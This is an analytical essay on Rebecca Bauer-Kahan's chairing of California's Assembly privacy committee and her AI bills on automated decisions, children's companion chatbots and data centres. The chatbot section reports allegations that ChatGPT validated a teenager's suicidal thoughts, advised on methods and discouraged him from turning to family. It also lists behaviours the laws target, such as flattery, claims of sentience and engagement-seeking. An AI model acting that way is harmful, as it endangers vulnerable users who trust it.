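# Rebecca Bauer-Kahan as chair of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee

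## The committee, its chair and the change in its agenda since 2023

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan is a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, the lower house of the state's legislature. She became chair of the Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee in November 2023. Most bills on artificial intelligence that reach the Assembly go through this committee, and several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters in California. Her own work on AI has focused on software that scores or ranks people, chatbots that children use, and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

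Bauer-Kahan is a lawyer who practised environmental law and later taught law at Santa Clara University and Golden Gate University. In 2018 she won her Assembly seat in the suburbs east of San Francisco.

Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas appointed Bauer-Kahan chair on 21 November 2023, replacing Jesse Gabriel with immediate effect. The choice is weak evidence of an AI policy motive, because Rivas appointed new chairs to seventeen standing committees in the same letter (California State Assembly, 2023). Gabriel moved to the Budget Committee, and Bauer-Kahan gave up the chair of Water, Parks and Wildlife. She already knew the subject from serving on the privacy committee as an ordinary member under Gabriel.

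Rivas reappointed her on 27 December 2024 for the 2025–26 session (Office of Speaker Robert Rivas, *Speaker Robert Rivas Announces New Assembly Committee Chair Appointments*, 2024). The committee's website still listed her as chair in mid-November 2026, and the session ended on 30 November. A new session opened on 7 December, for which the Speaker must choose a chair again. That day Rivas named James Ramos to lead a new committee on Native American affairs (Rickert, *California Creates First Standing Legislative Committee Dedicated to Native American Affairs*, 2026), but that appointment does not show who will chair the Privacy Committee. If Rivas keeps to the timetable of two years earlier, he will announce the full list of chairs at the end of December.

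### What the chair controls

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists its jurisdiction as privacy, personal information, data security, information technology, false advertising, charitable solicitations, weights and measures, and consumer protection generally. It also oversees the state's Department of Technology. The list does not include artificial intelligence, but the committee receives AI bills because nearly all of them concern information technology, personal data or consumers, and often all three.

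The Assembly Rules Committee, not the chair, decides which bills come to the committee. It refers each bill to one or more policy committees, which hear the bill on its merits before anyone considers its cost. The chair's power begins after this referral. The hearing of 13 January 2026 is a convenient example because it had only two bills, and they left the committee in different ways.

Both were two-year bills, held over from the first year of the session to the second. The state constitution gives such a bill until 31 January of the second year to leave the house where it started, so committees deal with held-over bills in January. Deadlines like this determine what happens to many bills well before any vote, a point McCormick (2026) makes about the whole Sacramento calendar in *The Clock Starts Monday*.

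Much of the chair's influence comes before the hearing. The committee has three policy consultants, a secretary and a science fellow, and the staff write the analysis that members read before they vote. Bill authors must submit their own amendments eleven days before the hearing, and interest groups that want their position in the analysis must send a letter by noon a week before it. In between, staff and author can bargain over the text, and the author knows that the chair will make a recommendation. Bauer-Kahan opened the January hearing by thanking both authors for working with the committee since the previous year, and said that both bills had "a high recommendation from the chair", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). She then limited testimony to two witnesses a side, three minutes each.

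The first bill was AB 1159, by Dawn Addis, on student data. It would allow companies to use information they collect from students for educational purposes only for those purposes, and would extend to college students the protections that schoolchildren already have. A witness for the sponsor described course software that asked college students how many sexual partners they had. The College Board and TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, opposed the bill, largely because it would restrict the use of student data to develop AI.

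Addis accepted the committee's amendments, including one that limited the AI provisions to generative AI. That amendment shows how much a chair can change a bill without voting on it. Bauer-Kahan reasoned that a child's data entered into a large language model might come out in an answer to a stranger, whereas a closed machine-learning tool inside a school does not expose it in the same way. When she suggested that state privacy law already covered the College Board's test data, the staff pointed out that the law does not cover nonprofits like the College Board, and she immediately corrected herself.

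Bauer-Kahan would not take up AB 1159's "private right of action", which would let individuals sue companies that break the law. She told the witnesses that this belonged to the Judiciary Committee, where the bill was going next. Her office's *Standing Committees* page lists product liability, tort liability and the Civil Code among Judiciary's subjects. The vice chair at the time, the Republican Diane Dixon, nonetheless withheld her vote over the provision because she feared class actions. Another Republican, Joe Patterson, warmly supported the bill, which passed 11–2. So the chair's recommendation carries weight, but members can and do ignore it.

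AB 883, the second bill, would automatically add elected officials and judges to the state system through which Californians tell data brokers to delete their information. After the murder of elected officials in Minnesota in 2025, Bauer-Kahan had introduced her own bill, found that Josh Lowenthal already had one, and merged the two. TechNet asked for exemptions and for more than the five days the bill gave brokers to comply. Bauer-Kahan replied that the existing data broker law was "settled, signed law" and that she would not reopen it. Alexandra Macedo, a Republican, asked TechNet whether it wanted to reopen the law. TechNet said no, and that it wanted a longer deadline and some alignment with the existing act. Bauer-Kahan apologised for the misunderstanding. The committee voted 14–0 to send the bill to the Appropriations Committee.

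The chair has much less control over a bill once it leaves her committee. Bauer-Kahan is one of several members of the Judiciary Committee. Buffy Wicks chaired Appropriations, which weighs what bills cost the state. That committee puts expensive bills on a "suspense file" and decides them in batches without debating each one, so a bill can die there even after its policy committee approves it unanimously. A bill that survives needs 41 of the 80 votes on the Assembly floor. An author who lacks the votes can move the bill to the inactive file, a list of bills that are ready for a vote but set aside, and call it back later in the same session. The Senate then puts the bill through its own policy committees, Appropriations Committee and floor vote. If senators amend it, the Assembly has to agree to the changes.

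The governor acts last and can veto a bill. Two-thirds of both houses can override a veto, but the legislature has not done so for decades. Gavin Newsom was governor throughout Bauer-Kahan's first three years as chair. Xavier Becerra takes over in January 2027. Miller and Kuang (2026) report in *‘Becerra era’* that he promised legislators a collaborative start but gave few details.

The chair therefore has the most influence early in a bill's passage, when it is before her committee. She can shape, delay or stop it there, but she has no comparable means of getting it passed, which takes the agreement of many other people. The Los Angeles Times' *California Assembly* (2023) listed her appointment under a headline about "the most powerful posts", a description that fits her power to stop bills.

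### Starting from known harms

Bauer-Kahan announced her priorities within weeks of her appointment. In December 2023, Sophia Bollag reported in the San Francisco Chronicle that the new chair wanted bills tailored to specific "known harms", such as bias in algorithms and the loss of privacy in medical records as doctors adopt AI. A month later, in an interview for Bloomberg Law's *AI To Be Top Focus for California Privacy Committee, Chair Says* (2024), she named children's online safety as a priority alongside the harms of AI. She also said she planned to play a significant part in AI legislation, since any AI bill would probably have to go through her committee.

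She used "known harms" to describe her bills, not as a worked-out theory. Still, there is an argument behind the phrase, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A law has to name the conduct it covers and the people it protects.
2. A harm that has already happened supplies both. If a landlord's screening software turns away one group of tenants more often than another, legislators can find out who uses it, who loses by it, and at what point a test or a warning would have helped.
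3. AI already causes harms of this kind, and enough of them to justify legislation.
4. A legislature can handle only so many AI bills in a year, and a badly aimed one has a price, because companies then spend money on compliance that protects nobody.

So legislators should begin with the harms on record. I-told-you-so warnings about future machines can wait their turn.

The first premise is close to a truism, and the fourth is hard to deny of a committee with three consultants. The argument's weak point is its unstated assumption that the legislature can safely wait because the first case of a new harm will be small enough to learn from. That is plausible for tenant screening, since the state can pass a law after the first complaints and still help most of the people the software would have hurt. It is not plausible when the first case is a catastrophe, such as a model helping someone make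 a dangerous pathogen, because a legislature that waits for a record of that harm will get its evidence too late to use it.

The objection also applies to harms short of catastrophe, because under a policy of acting on known harms, somebody has to suffer a harm before it becomes known. Companion chatbots were not among the examples Bauer-Kahan gave in December 2023. Adam's Law, the 2026 statute on children's use of these chatbots, is named after a teenager who died in 2025.

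A defender can answer that "first" does not mean "only", and that good evidence of a danger should count as knowledge even before anyone gets hurt. The second point seems too broad to me if it covers every danger that someone can demonstrate in a laboratory, because "known harms" would then exclude very little. The phrase is a sensible way to decide which bills get scarce staff time first, but it fails as a test of whether a bill deserves a hearing, because it would screen out the bills where a mistake would do the most harm.

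Bauer-Kahan has not applied it as such a test. She based her amendment to AB 1159 on the possibility that a child's data could come out of a language model because of how these models work, and she cited no child to whom this had happened. At the same hearing, Dixon treated uncertainty as a reason to regulate, whereas the known-harms argument suggests the opposite. Dixon said that after three years of talking about AI, "no one can predict the future on this whatsoever", so whatever guardrails the state could set up would be beneficial.

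### How the agenda changed

The change in the committee's business is easy to see, but its cause is harder to identify. At the first hearing of Bauer-Kahan's chairmanship, on 9 January 2024, the members approved a single bill 10–0 without debate, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). January hearings are always short of bills, so a summer hearing, when bills come over from the Senate, gives a better idea of the load. The hearing index in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* lists seven Senate bills for 16 July 2025, with the time the committee spent on each. The count below treats a bill as an AI bill if its official title names artificial intelligence or automated decision systems.

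| Bill | Subject | Minutes | AI bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers of AI models | 37 | Yes |
| SB 720 | Automated traffic enforcement | 22 | No |
| SB 52 | Algorithms that set rental terms | 21 | Borderline |
| SB 766 | Scams in car sales | 18 | No |
| SB 7 | Automated decision systems in employment | 17 | Yes |
| SB 11 | AI technology | 12 | Yes |
| SB 833 | Human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure | 9 | Yes |

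Under the strict rule, four of the seven bills were about AI, and they took 75 of the 136 minutes. Including the rental bill raises the totals to five bills and 96 minutes. That September, the committee spent another 24 minutes on SB 53, which became the state's law on frontier AI.

One day in July cannot establish a trend from 2023 to 2026, but it does show where the committee's work comes from. Senators wrote all seven of these bills and the Senate had already passed them, so the AI share of that afternoon's agenda reflects the Senate's interests. Bauer-Kahan would have faced much the same bills whatever her own priorities, and so would Gabriel. The rise in the committee's AI bills from year to year therefore mostly reflects the spread of interest in AI across the legislature, rather than the influence of its chair.

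Her own choices show up partly in hearings without bills, which a chair can call to question experts or agencies. The same index lists six such sessions of an hour or more between August 2025 and March 2026, about fourteen hours in all. It doesn't give their subjects, so they are a sign of an active committee but can't be counted as work on AI.

The bills she chose to write are better evidence of how the agenda changed. She continued to work on algorithmic bias, the first of the known harms, through AB 1018, her bill on automated decisions. Children became more central. In June 2026 her office announced that the Assembly had passed thirteen of her bills that year, in a release that the Livermore Chamber carried as *Bauer-Kahan Advances 13 Bills to the Senate*. The first bill it described concerned companion chatbots, and another would stop youth programmes from making a child's participation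 depend on permission to use the child's image in marketing. At the January hearing she had said that protecting California's children was one of the things she loved about the committee, "as a mom specifically". The main new subject is frontier AI, which was absent from the examples of 2023 and first reached the committee through other people's bills.

### Four other AI bills

Four more of Bauer-Kahan's bills fall outside her three main subjects. Two of them, both short bills that lay legal groundwork, became law in September 2024.

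AB 2885 replaced the differing definitions of artificial intelligence in separate California statutes with a common one. It covers an engineered or machine-based system, with some degree of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition imposes no duties by itself, but it makes it harder for a company whose product counts as AI under one statute to argue that the same product doesn't under another.

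AB 1008 amended the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law, to clarify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. Before that, a developer could argue that a trained model contains only numbers, not anyone's address. The amendment answers that argument by focusing on what the system can output. Bauer-Kahan applied the same reasoning to the student data bill sixteen months later. The statute leaves a practical difficulty, because removing one person's details from a trained model is harder than deleting a row from a database.

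AB 412, a copyright bill introduced in 2025, would require developers of generative AI to document the copyrighted material they used in training and to answer rights holders who ask whether their work was included. The bill passed the Assembly and became a two-year bill in the Senate in July 2025, which gave it until the end of August 2026 to pass.

AB 1577, a 2026 bill on the electricity used by AI, would require data centres to report their energy use and efficiency to the California Energy Commission every month. Anyone proposing a new data centre would have to give local agencies an estimate of its consumption as part of the permit process. Bauer-Kahan's office presented the bill as protection for ratepayers, who might otherwise pay for the growth of data centres through their electricity bills. By June 2026 the Assembly had passed it 57–16 and sent it to the Senate, a narrower margin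 than the 72–0 vote for the bill on children's images.

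## Automated decisions about people: AB 331, AB 2930 and AB 1018

Bauer-Kahan's longest-running AI project is a bill to regulate software that helps decide who gets a home, a job or a loan. She introduced it three times, as AB 331 in 2023, AB 2930 in 2024 and AB 1018 in 2025, but none became law. The final text of AB 1018 shows most clearly what she wanted and how much she was willing to compromise.

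### What AB 1018 covered

The bill's duties depend on four definitions in the text of 28 August 2026, which CalMatters' *AB 1018* reproduces:

- An *automated decision system* (ADS) is a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that issues a simplified output such as a score, classification or recommendation. Its purpose or use must be to assist or replace human discretion, and it must materially affect people.
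- A *consequential decision* is a decision or action about a person that relates to the provision of, or that person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation for, something in one of seven areas: employment, education, housing, health care, financial services, government benefits and insurance.
- A *covered ADS* is one designed or used to profile someone for a consequential decision. Profiling means taking in a person's information and issuing a simplified output that evaluates the person or predicts something about them.
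- An *adverse outcome* is a refusal, a withdrawal or a material reduction. It can also be an offer on materially worse terms than similar people get, if those terms are likely to limit, delay, effectively deny or fundamentally alter the person's access.

A tenant-screening score that leads a landlord to refuse an applicant fits all four. The staff of Bauer-Kahan's committee took the same view in 2025. In their view, giving a landlord a file of background information would not count, but running the file through an algorithm to get a score or a yes-or-no answer generally would. The bill makes an exception for consumer credit scores, so a landlord who looked only at an applicant's credit score would have no obligations to her under the bill, even though a statistical model also produces that score.

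A spreadsheet that ranks applicants is a harder case. AB 1018 adds spreadsheets to the list of exclusions in the state's existing definition of an ADS, alongside calculators and databases. The State Water Board had complained in 2025 that the bill could cover ordinary Excel workbooks. An employer who sorts a list by years of experience is clearly outside the bill. If the worksheet's formulas apply a statistical model to each applicant, a court could rule either way. The list of exclusions ends with "other compilation of data or information", which suggests that it exempts spreadsheets as places to store data, not models that run in them.

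A manager who pastes forty CVs into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking is profiling the applicants by any ordinary standard, but a covered ADS does not include generative AI that is "not intended or advertised" for profiling people in this way. The clause doesn't specify whose intention counts. If it is the manager's, the bill applies. The word "advertised" suggests it is the developer's, in which case the manager owes the applicants nothing under the bill, while a competitor who bought a dedicated hiring tool for the same job has to notify its applicants. This looks like the biggest gap in the bill, since a general chatbot is the tool a manager is most likely to have at hand.

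A bank that grants a loan at a higher rate has not refused the borrower, so she has to rely on the second kind of adverse outcome. A rate she cannot afford probably limits her access to credit, but an extra quarter of a percentage point probably does not. She rarely knows what the bank offered similar people, so in practice the bank itself would decide whether it owed her an explanation. A lender whose federal credit notices already contain the required information would not have to send another notice.

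### What a refused tenant would get

Suppose a property company with 200 employees buys an applicant's screening score and refuses her because an eviction record lowered it. The record belongs to someone else with the same name.

The developer must already have given the company instructions for using the score. Before the decision is final, the company must give the applicant clear notice that it uses a covered ADS and tell her how to find out what kinds of personal information the system assesses. A general notice on its website is enough. Within 30 days of the refusal, it must send her a plain description of the decision and the score's role in it, with instructions for requesting more information. If she asks, it has 30 business days to tell her which of her characteristics the system measured, where the data came from, which parameters weighed most heavily and whether a person reviewed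 the result.

She can now see the eviction record and ask the company to correct it, with documents to prove the mistake. The company again has 30 business days to respond. If the correction would change the outcome, the company must correct the decision within another 30 days, "if feasible". A company that used every deadline would take nearly five months, and by then somebody else would probably be living in the flat. The company would then have to give her an explanation and the option of having it delete her data. She can also appeal against the refusal. The company must give reasons if it rejects the appeal, but the employee who refused her can decide it.

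The amendments of 28 August also moved the description of these rights into the material that the company sends only on request, so an applicant who does not ask may never learn that she can appeal. A landlord with 25 employees or fewer must send applicants the notices but need not offer correction or appeal. An employer that uses software to sort CVs by genuine job requirements need not send the notice after the decision, though a rejected candidate still has the right to appeal.

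### How the three bills stopped

AB 331 predates Bauer-Kahan's time as chair. It would have required developers and deployers (the companies and agencies that use automated decision systems on people) to assess their systems' impact every year, and banned the use of systems that contributed to discrimination. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held it on the suspense file in 2023.

Bauer-Kahan was chair when she introduced AB 2930, which covered both government and private users. The Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to private employers. The bill was poised to pass, according to JD Supra's *Landmark AI Discrimination Bill Stalls Out in California Legislature*, but lawmakers could not agree on a final version before the session ended. It died on the Senate's inactive file.

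AB 1018 restored the wide scope. It passed Bauer-Kahan's own committee 9–3 in April 2025 and the full Assembly 50–16 on 2 June, with thirteen members not voting. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 11–2 in July and Appropriations 5–2 in August. In the last hours of the year's session, Bauer-Kahan held it back as a two-year bill. The delay would allow more time to talk to Governor Newsom and more than 70 opponents, Johnson reported in *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation*. Concerns from the technology industry helped to stop the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025). Opponents also included hospitals, banks, insurers, several counties, the University of California and the state's Department of Insurance.

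AB 1018 sat on the inactive file until 21 August 2026, ten days before the legislature's deadline, according to the history in FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems*. It had been cut substantially when it returned, and it was cut again a week later. The right to opt out of an automated decision had already been removed in July 2025.

| | Text of September 2025 | Text of 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
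| Testing for bias | Yearly impact assessment by the developer | None |
| Independent audit | Developers, from 2030 | None |
| Areas of decision | 16, including utilities, criminal justice and elections | 7 |
| Explanation afterwards | Every covered decision, within 5 days | Adverse outcomes, within 30 days |
| Correction and appeal | Every covered decision | Adverse outcomes, if the deployer has more than 25 employees |
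| Government users | State and local agencies | Local agencies |
| Who can sue | Attorney General, some local prosecutors, two state labour and civil rights authorities | Attorney General, usually after 60 days' warning until 2030 |
| Maximum penalty | $25,000 per violation | $25,000 per violation |

The loss of the first two rows matters most. A rejected tenant can find a mistake in her own file, but she cannot tell from it whether the software turns away Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances. Finding that pattern requires comparing many decisions. Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which Senate Judiciary Committee staff used as an example in 2025, was trained on ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and did not rate women fairly. Amazon's own specialists discovered the problem, which a rejected applicant might have missed even with a full explanation of her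 one-star score.

The bill Bauer-Kahan brought back was mainly about errors in individual cases, whereas AB 331 had been about discrimination against groups. The Senate's analysis of 30 August still included a letter from TechEquity Action, the bill's sponsor, and its allies praising the bill for making companies test their tools before use, although the amendments had removed that requirement nine days earlier. The analysis listed the Service Employees International Union's California branch, a co-sponsor in the previous analysis, only as a supporter.

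AB 1018 then lapsed without a Senate vote. Its last recorded action is the order to third reading on 30 August, which made it ready for a floor vote, and the legislature finished its work the next day. In December, CalMatters' record still showed no vote. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, also omits it from a list of the main AI bills that passed. Timing alone may have prevented a vote. The state constitution requires the final text of a bill to be public for 72 hours before a vote, so amendments on 28 August left one day for the Senate to pass the bill and the Assembly to accept the changes. Because the two-year session is over, a fourth attempt needs a new bill.

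### The right to contest a decision

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) presents Bauer-Kahan's argument for the bill. She argues that software now shapes decisions about housing, work and much else, and that flaws such as unrepresentative data and faulty classifications often lead to biased or unfair results. The software's role "is hidden from consumers", and people cannot contest a decision without knowing that software shaped it. She therefore argues that the law should require companies to tell people when software is involved, explain the result and hear an appeal.

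The claim that secrecy leaves people helpless is hard to dispute, because the tenant in the example had no reason to look for a stranger's eviction record. Opponents mostly dispute the argument's other steps.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce answered the criticism of flawed software by arguing that human decisions may be just as biased, and that software at least leaves a record that someone can use to find and fix the bias. It also argued that if the law makes software expensive and risky, companies will go back to human judgement and its prejudices. TechEquity Action and its allies cited cases, including lending models that they said were twice as likely to deny Black applicants as white applicants with the same financial profile, and a health care system that underestimated how ill Black patients were. The Chamber's point about records seems to me to support the bill,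 since a record is no use to a rejected applicant who cannot see it. Its point about incentives is stronger, because a landlord who used fairer software would have to explain a refusal, while one who acted on a hunch would not.

The Chamber's coalition also argued that there was no gap in the law to fill, because California's anti-discrimination laws are "rights-based and not technology-specific" and so already ban discrimination by algorithm. CCIA (2025), a trade association for computer and communications companies, pointed to newer employment regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, which took effect in October 2025. The committee's staff answered that AB 1018 would complement such laws by making companies test their systems and keep records that people could use in lawsuits. That was a good answer in 2025, but it became much weaker when the testing requirement was removed. Still,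 a right not to suffer discrimination is hard to use without knowing how the decision was made, and the existing laws do little for someone harmed by a simple mistake.

The cost estimates in the debate predate the removal of audits from the bill. In 2025, Senate Appropriations staff collected estimates of $42 million initially and $24 million a year for the University of California's health system, and possibly hundreds of millions a year for local agencies across the state. Both figures included the cost of audits. The floor analysis of 30 August 2026 repeated them, so it gave senators no estimate for the amended bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill would still be expensive because businesses would have to work out which of their systems it covered, write notices, set up appeals, change their IT and train staff. Supporters could respond that the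 bill lets businesses reuse notices that other laws already require and exempts smaller employers from appeals. The committee's staff conceded in 2025 that appeals raised real practical problems, for instance when an employer has already given the job to someone else.

Opponents feared liability because of the penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. AB 2930 had applied that penalty only to discrimination, but AB 1018 applied it to any breach, including errors that harmed nobody. The bill also left unclear how violations would be counted, so a faulty website notice that a thousand applicants read might be one violation or a thousand. The staff agreed that this might need clarifying. The final text did not clarify it, but it required courts to weigh the seriousness of the misconduct and the defendant's means, and it gave most first offenders 60 days to fix the problem.

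The last objection was that every state would write its own rules. Colorado had passed a broad law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and Virginia's governor had vetoed another in 2025. The Orange County Business Council warned in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) that such a patchwork makes it more expensive to build and use the same technology everywhere. Supporters replied that the federal government was retreating from AI safeguards, which left the states to act. The committee's staff saw "virtue in uniformity", provided that the common standard was strong enough. The objection is a reason to want a federal law, but a weaker reason for California to wait when none is expected, particularly as its market is large enough for other states to copy its rules.

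In 2025 the Chamber's coalition asked for the bill to drop third-party audits, drop opt-outs, make the Attorney General the only enforcer, and exempt businesses with 100 employees or fewer. By August 2026 it had won the first three changes and a partial exemption with a threshold of 25 employees. A few groups, including the California Bankers Association, had left the list of opponents by the end of that month, but most had not. OCBC called the changes "meaningful improvements" but stayed opposed because the bill still created new duties and liability, an objection that no amendment could have met without removing the bill's substance.

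### The No Robo Bosses Act

A narrower bill, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 947 (the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026), passed in the same weeks. Newsom signed it at the end of September, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

The act forbids employers to rely solely on an ADS when they discipline or dismiss a worker. No other state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). An employer who relies *primarily* on an ADS must have a human corroborate its output, notify the worker and, on request, describe the data behind the decision. The act also forbids employers to punish workers because an ADS predicts they will exercise their legal rights.

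For the decisions it covers, SB 947 is stricter than AB 1018. Bauer-Kahan's bill would have let a company leave a decision entirely to software, as long as it gave notice and heard appeals. SB 947 requires a person to be involved before the worker loses the job, which protects the worker more than an appeal five months later. But its duties begin only when the software is the main basis for the decision, whereas AB 1018 applied even to software that only assisted. An employer can try to avoid those duties by adding a supervisor's opinion to the file, though a supervisor who agrees with every recommendation may provide very little corroboration.

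SB 947's narrower scope probably helped it pass. AB 1018 gave hospitals, lenders, insurers, landlords and county governments reasons to object, while SB 947 affected them only as employers and was a priority for organised labour. In an interview for *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the new worker protections a breakthrough and said that until then there had been "literally no rules of the road". Her claim leaves out the Civil Rights Council's regulations, but it is nearly true of dismissals in which nobody alleges discrimination.

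The act does not cover any of the four cases above. The tenant and the borrower are not employees, and the people in the spreadsheet and in the chatbot's ranking are still job applicants.

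## Children and companion chatbots: from AB 1064 to Adam's Law

Bauer-Kahan's work on chatbots led to a law, but only after a veto and in a form quite unlike her first bill. The law responds to the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, advised him on methods and discouraged him from turning to his family. The chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did, according to court filings cited in *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2026). Raine was using a general assistant, not an app sold as a companion, so a law for cases like his needs a broad definition of the chatbots it covers.

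### What counts as a companion chatbot

California's definition of a companion chatbot comes from SB 243, a 2025 law by Senator Steve Padilla, and Adam's Law keeps it. The definition covers AI systems that converse in ordinary language, adapt their human-like answers to the user and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Signs of this capability include human-like traits and the ability to sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants.

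Apps for role-play with invented characters are easy to classify as companion chatbots. Replika, Character.AI and Nomi market personas for friendship, romance or mentoring, which are social needs under any interpretation of the term.

A general assistant that a teenager confides in is probably covered too, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its maker built it for. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Bauer-Kahan's committee staff named ChatGPT and Gemini as examples in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), since many such systems use emotional language and can recall earlier chats. A company that switches off memory for children, as Adam's Law generally requires, might argue that its assistant no longer meets the definition. That argument would probably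 fail, because a parent can switch memory back on, so the system can still sustain a relationship.

A shop's customer service bot is exempt, even if its underlying model can hold long conversations about loneliness. The exemption makes sense for a bot that handles orders and refunds, but it would be harder to defend if the shop gave the bot a name, a personality and a memory of regular customers.

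### Three legal standards

Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect the following January. It required operators, the companies that make these chatbots available to Californians, to disclose that a chatbot was AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators also needed a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services. For users they knew to be minors, they had to add a reminder every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. These rules left the product much as it was. A chatbot could still play the role of a 13-year-old's girlfriend at any hour, provided that it showed the notices and avoided sexually explicit content.

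Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 went much further. It would have banned offering a companion chatbot to a child "unless the companion chatbot is not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour, which the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without professional supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
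- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- erotic or sexually explicit interaction
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes above factual accuracy or the child's safety
- optimising engagement at the expense of these safeguards

The Senate passed the bill 31–6 and the Assembly gave its final approval 60–8. Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243. He wrote that AB 1064's broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on chatbots for minors, who need to learn how to use AI safely.

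His objection has merit. A large language model can produce almost any text given the right prompt and enough attempts, and after the Raine case a company would struggle to claim that harmful advice was unforeseeable. A cautious lawyer would have told the company to keep minors out. But AB 1064 also defined companion chatbots more narrowly, covering only systems that asked unprompted questions about the user's emotions. The ban would not have applied to a plainer assistant that asked no such questions, so a company could have offered one to children. The veto message doesn't address that possibility.

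Adam's Law (SB 1119) replaces the ban with a duty to take "reasonable measures to prevent" fourteen listed outputs. If a chatbot encouraged a child to stop eating, the company would have broken AB 1064 by offering a chatbot that could foreseeably do this. Under Adam's Law, a court would look at how the company tested the chatbot and whether it fixed the failures it knew about. A company that had done enough would not be liable under this provision, even though the child came to harm. This largely addresses Newsom's objection, because a company can comply without excluding teenagers. But it is unclear what "reasonable" requires, and the courts will have to settle that.

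This softer duty applies to a longer list of chatbot behaviors, which now includes simulated romance, claims to be sentient or human, requests for purchases to keep the relationship going, and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The law also replaces the reference to factual accuracy with a clause against praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". Critics had complained that the earlier wording would make companies and regulators the judges of what is factual, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

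Some companies may still exclude minors, since operators that do so avoid almost all of the requirements except the age check. Excluding minors will often be the cheapest choice for a company with few teenage customers. Character.AI announced a ban on minors in 2025, after several lawsuits.

### From the veto to a joint bill

Bauer-Kahan planned to bring the vetoed bill back, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Faces Pressure Campaign Over AI Chatbots' Child Safety* (2025). By then, Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, and OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed it, were also preparing rival ballot initiatives on the subject. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's initiative largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's contained new bans. On 9 January 2026, the two groups merged their initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

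According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*, Bauer-Kahan welcomed the alliance but said that "the legislature's role remains unchanged". Padilla objected to putting the rules in the state constitution, where they would be hard to update. Other child-safety groups criticised the measure as full of loopholes, and its backers put it on hold. The committee's staff still described the 2026 bills as building on the measure's framework of age checks, risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy rules and audits.

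There were two such bills, AB 2023 by Wicks and Bauer-Kahan and SB 1119 by Padilla, and the three legislators amended them together. AB 2023 passed the Assembly 66–8 on 26 May, as LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) records. Running the same proposal through both houses gave the legislators a second bill in case one stalled. They didn't need both, and Padilla moved AB 2023 to the inactive file on 30 August. SB 1119 won final approval the next day, with votes of 64–4 in the Assembly and 39–0 in the Senate. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children* lists all three legislators as SB 1119's authors.

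Industry groups gained a lot in the negotiations. The July text of SB 1119 required annual risk assessments and audits, allowed punitive damages, and gave operators 12 hours to warn a linked parent of a substantial risk to a child. The final text contains none of these provisions. It also omits the term "excessively sycophantic", which the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition had called subjective. But it is stricter on notifications, which must be off by default at all hours rather than only at certain times, as in the earlier version.

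Amendments on 28 August narrowed the grounds on which families could sue. Politico reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to reach Newsom that week, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids' AI Chatbot Safety Bill Passed*. It is unclear whether this affected the amendments, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly. OpenAI endorsed the bill on 31 August. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, praised it for preserving educational tools and responsible uses of memory.

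### What Adam's Law requires

Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Its duties begin in stages, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Age checks |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, crisis protocols, default limits, measures against harmful outputs, advertising limits |
| 1 January 2028 | The Attorney General's public complaint system |
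| 1 January 2029 | First audits of existing chatbots |
| 1 January 2032 | End of the audit exemption for operators with revenue under $500 million |

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special rules for minors when it takes effect in January 2027, but the replacement rules do not start until July. This appears to leave a six-month gap in which state chatbot law will not require break reminders for children or measures to protect them from sexual content. SB 243's suicide protocol, which covers all users, stays in force.

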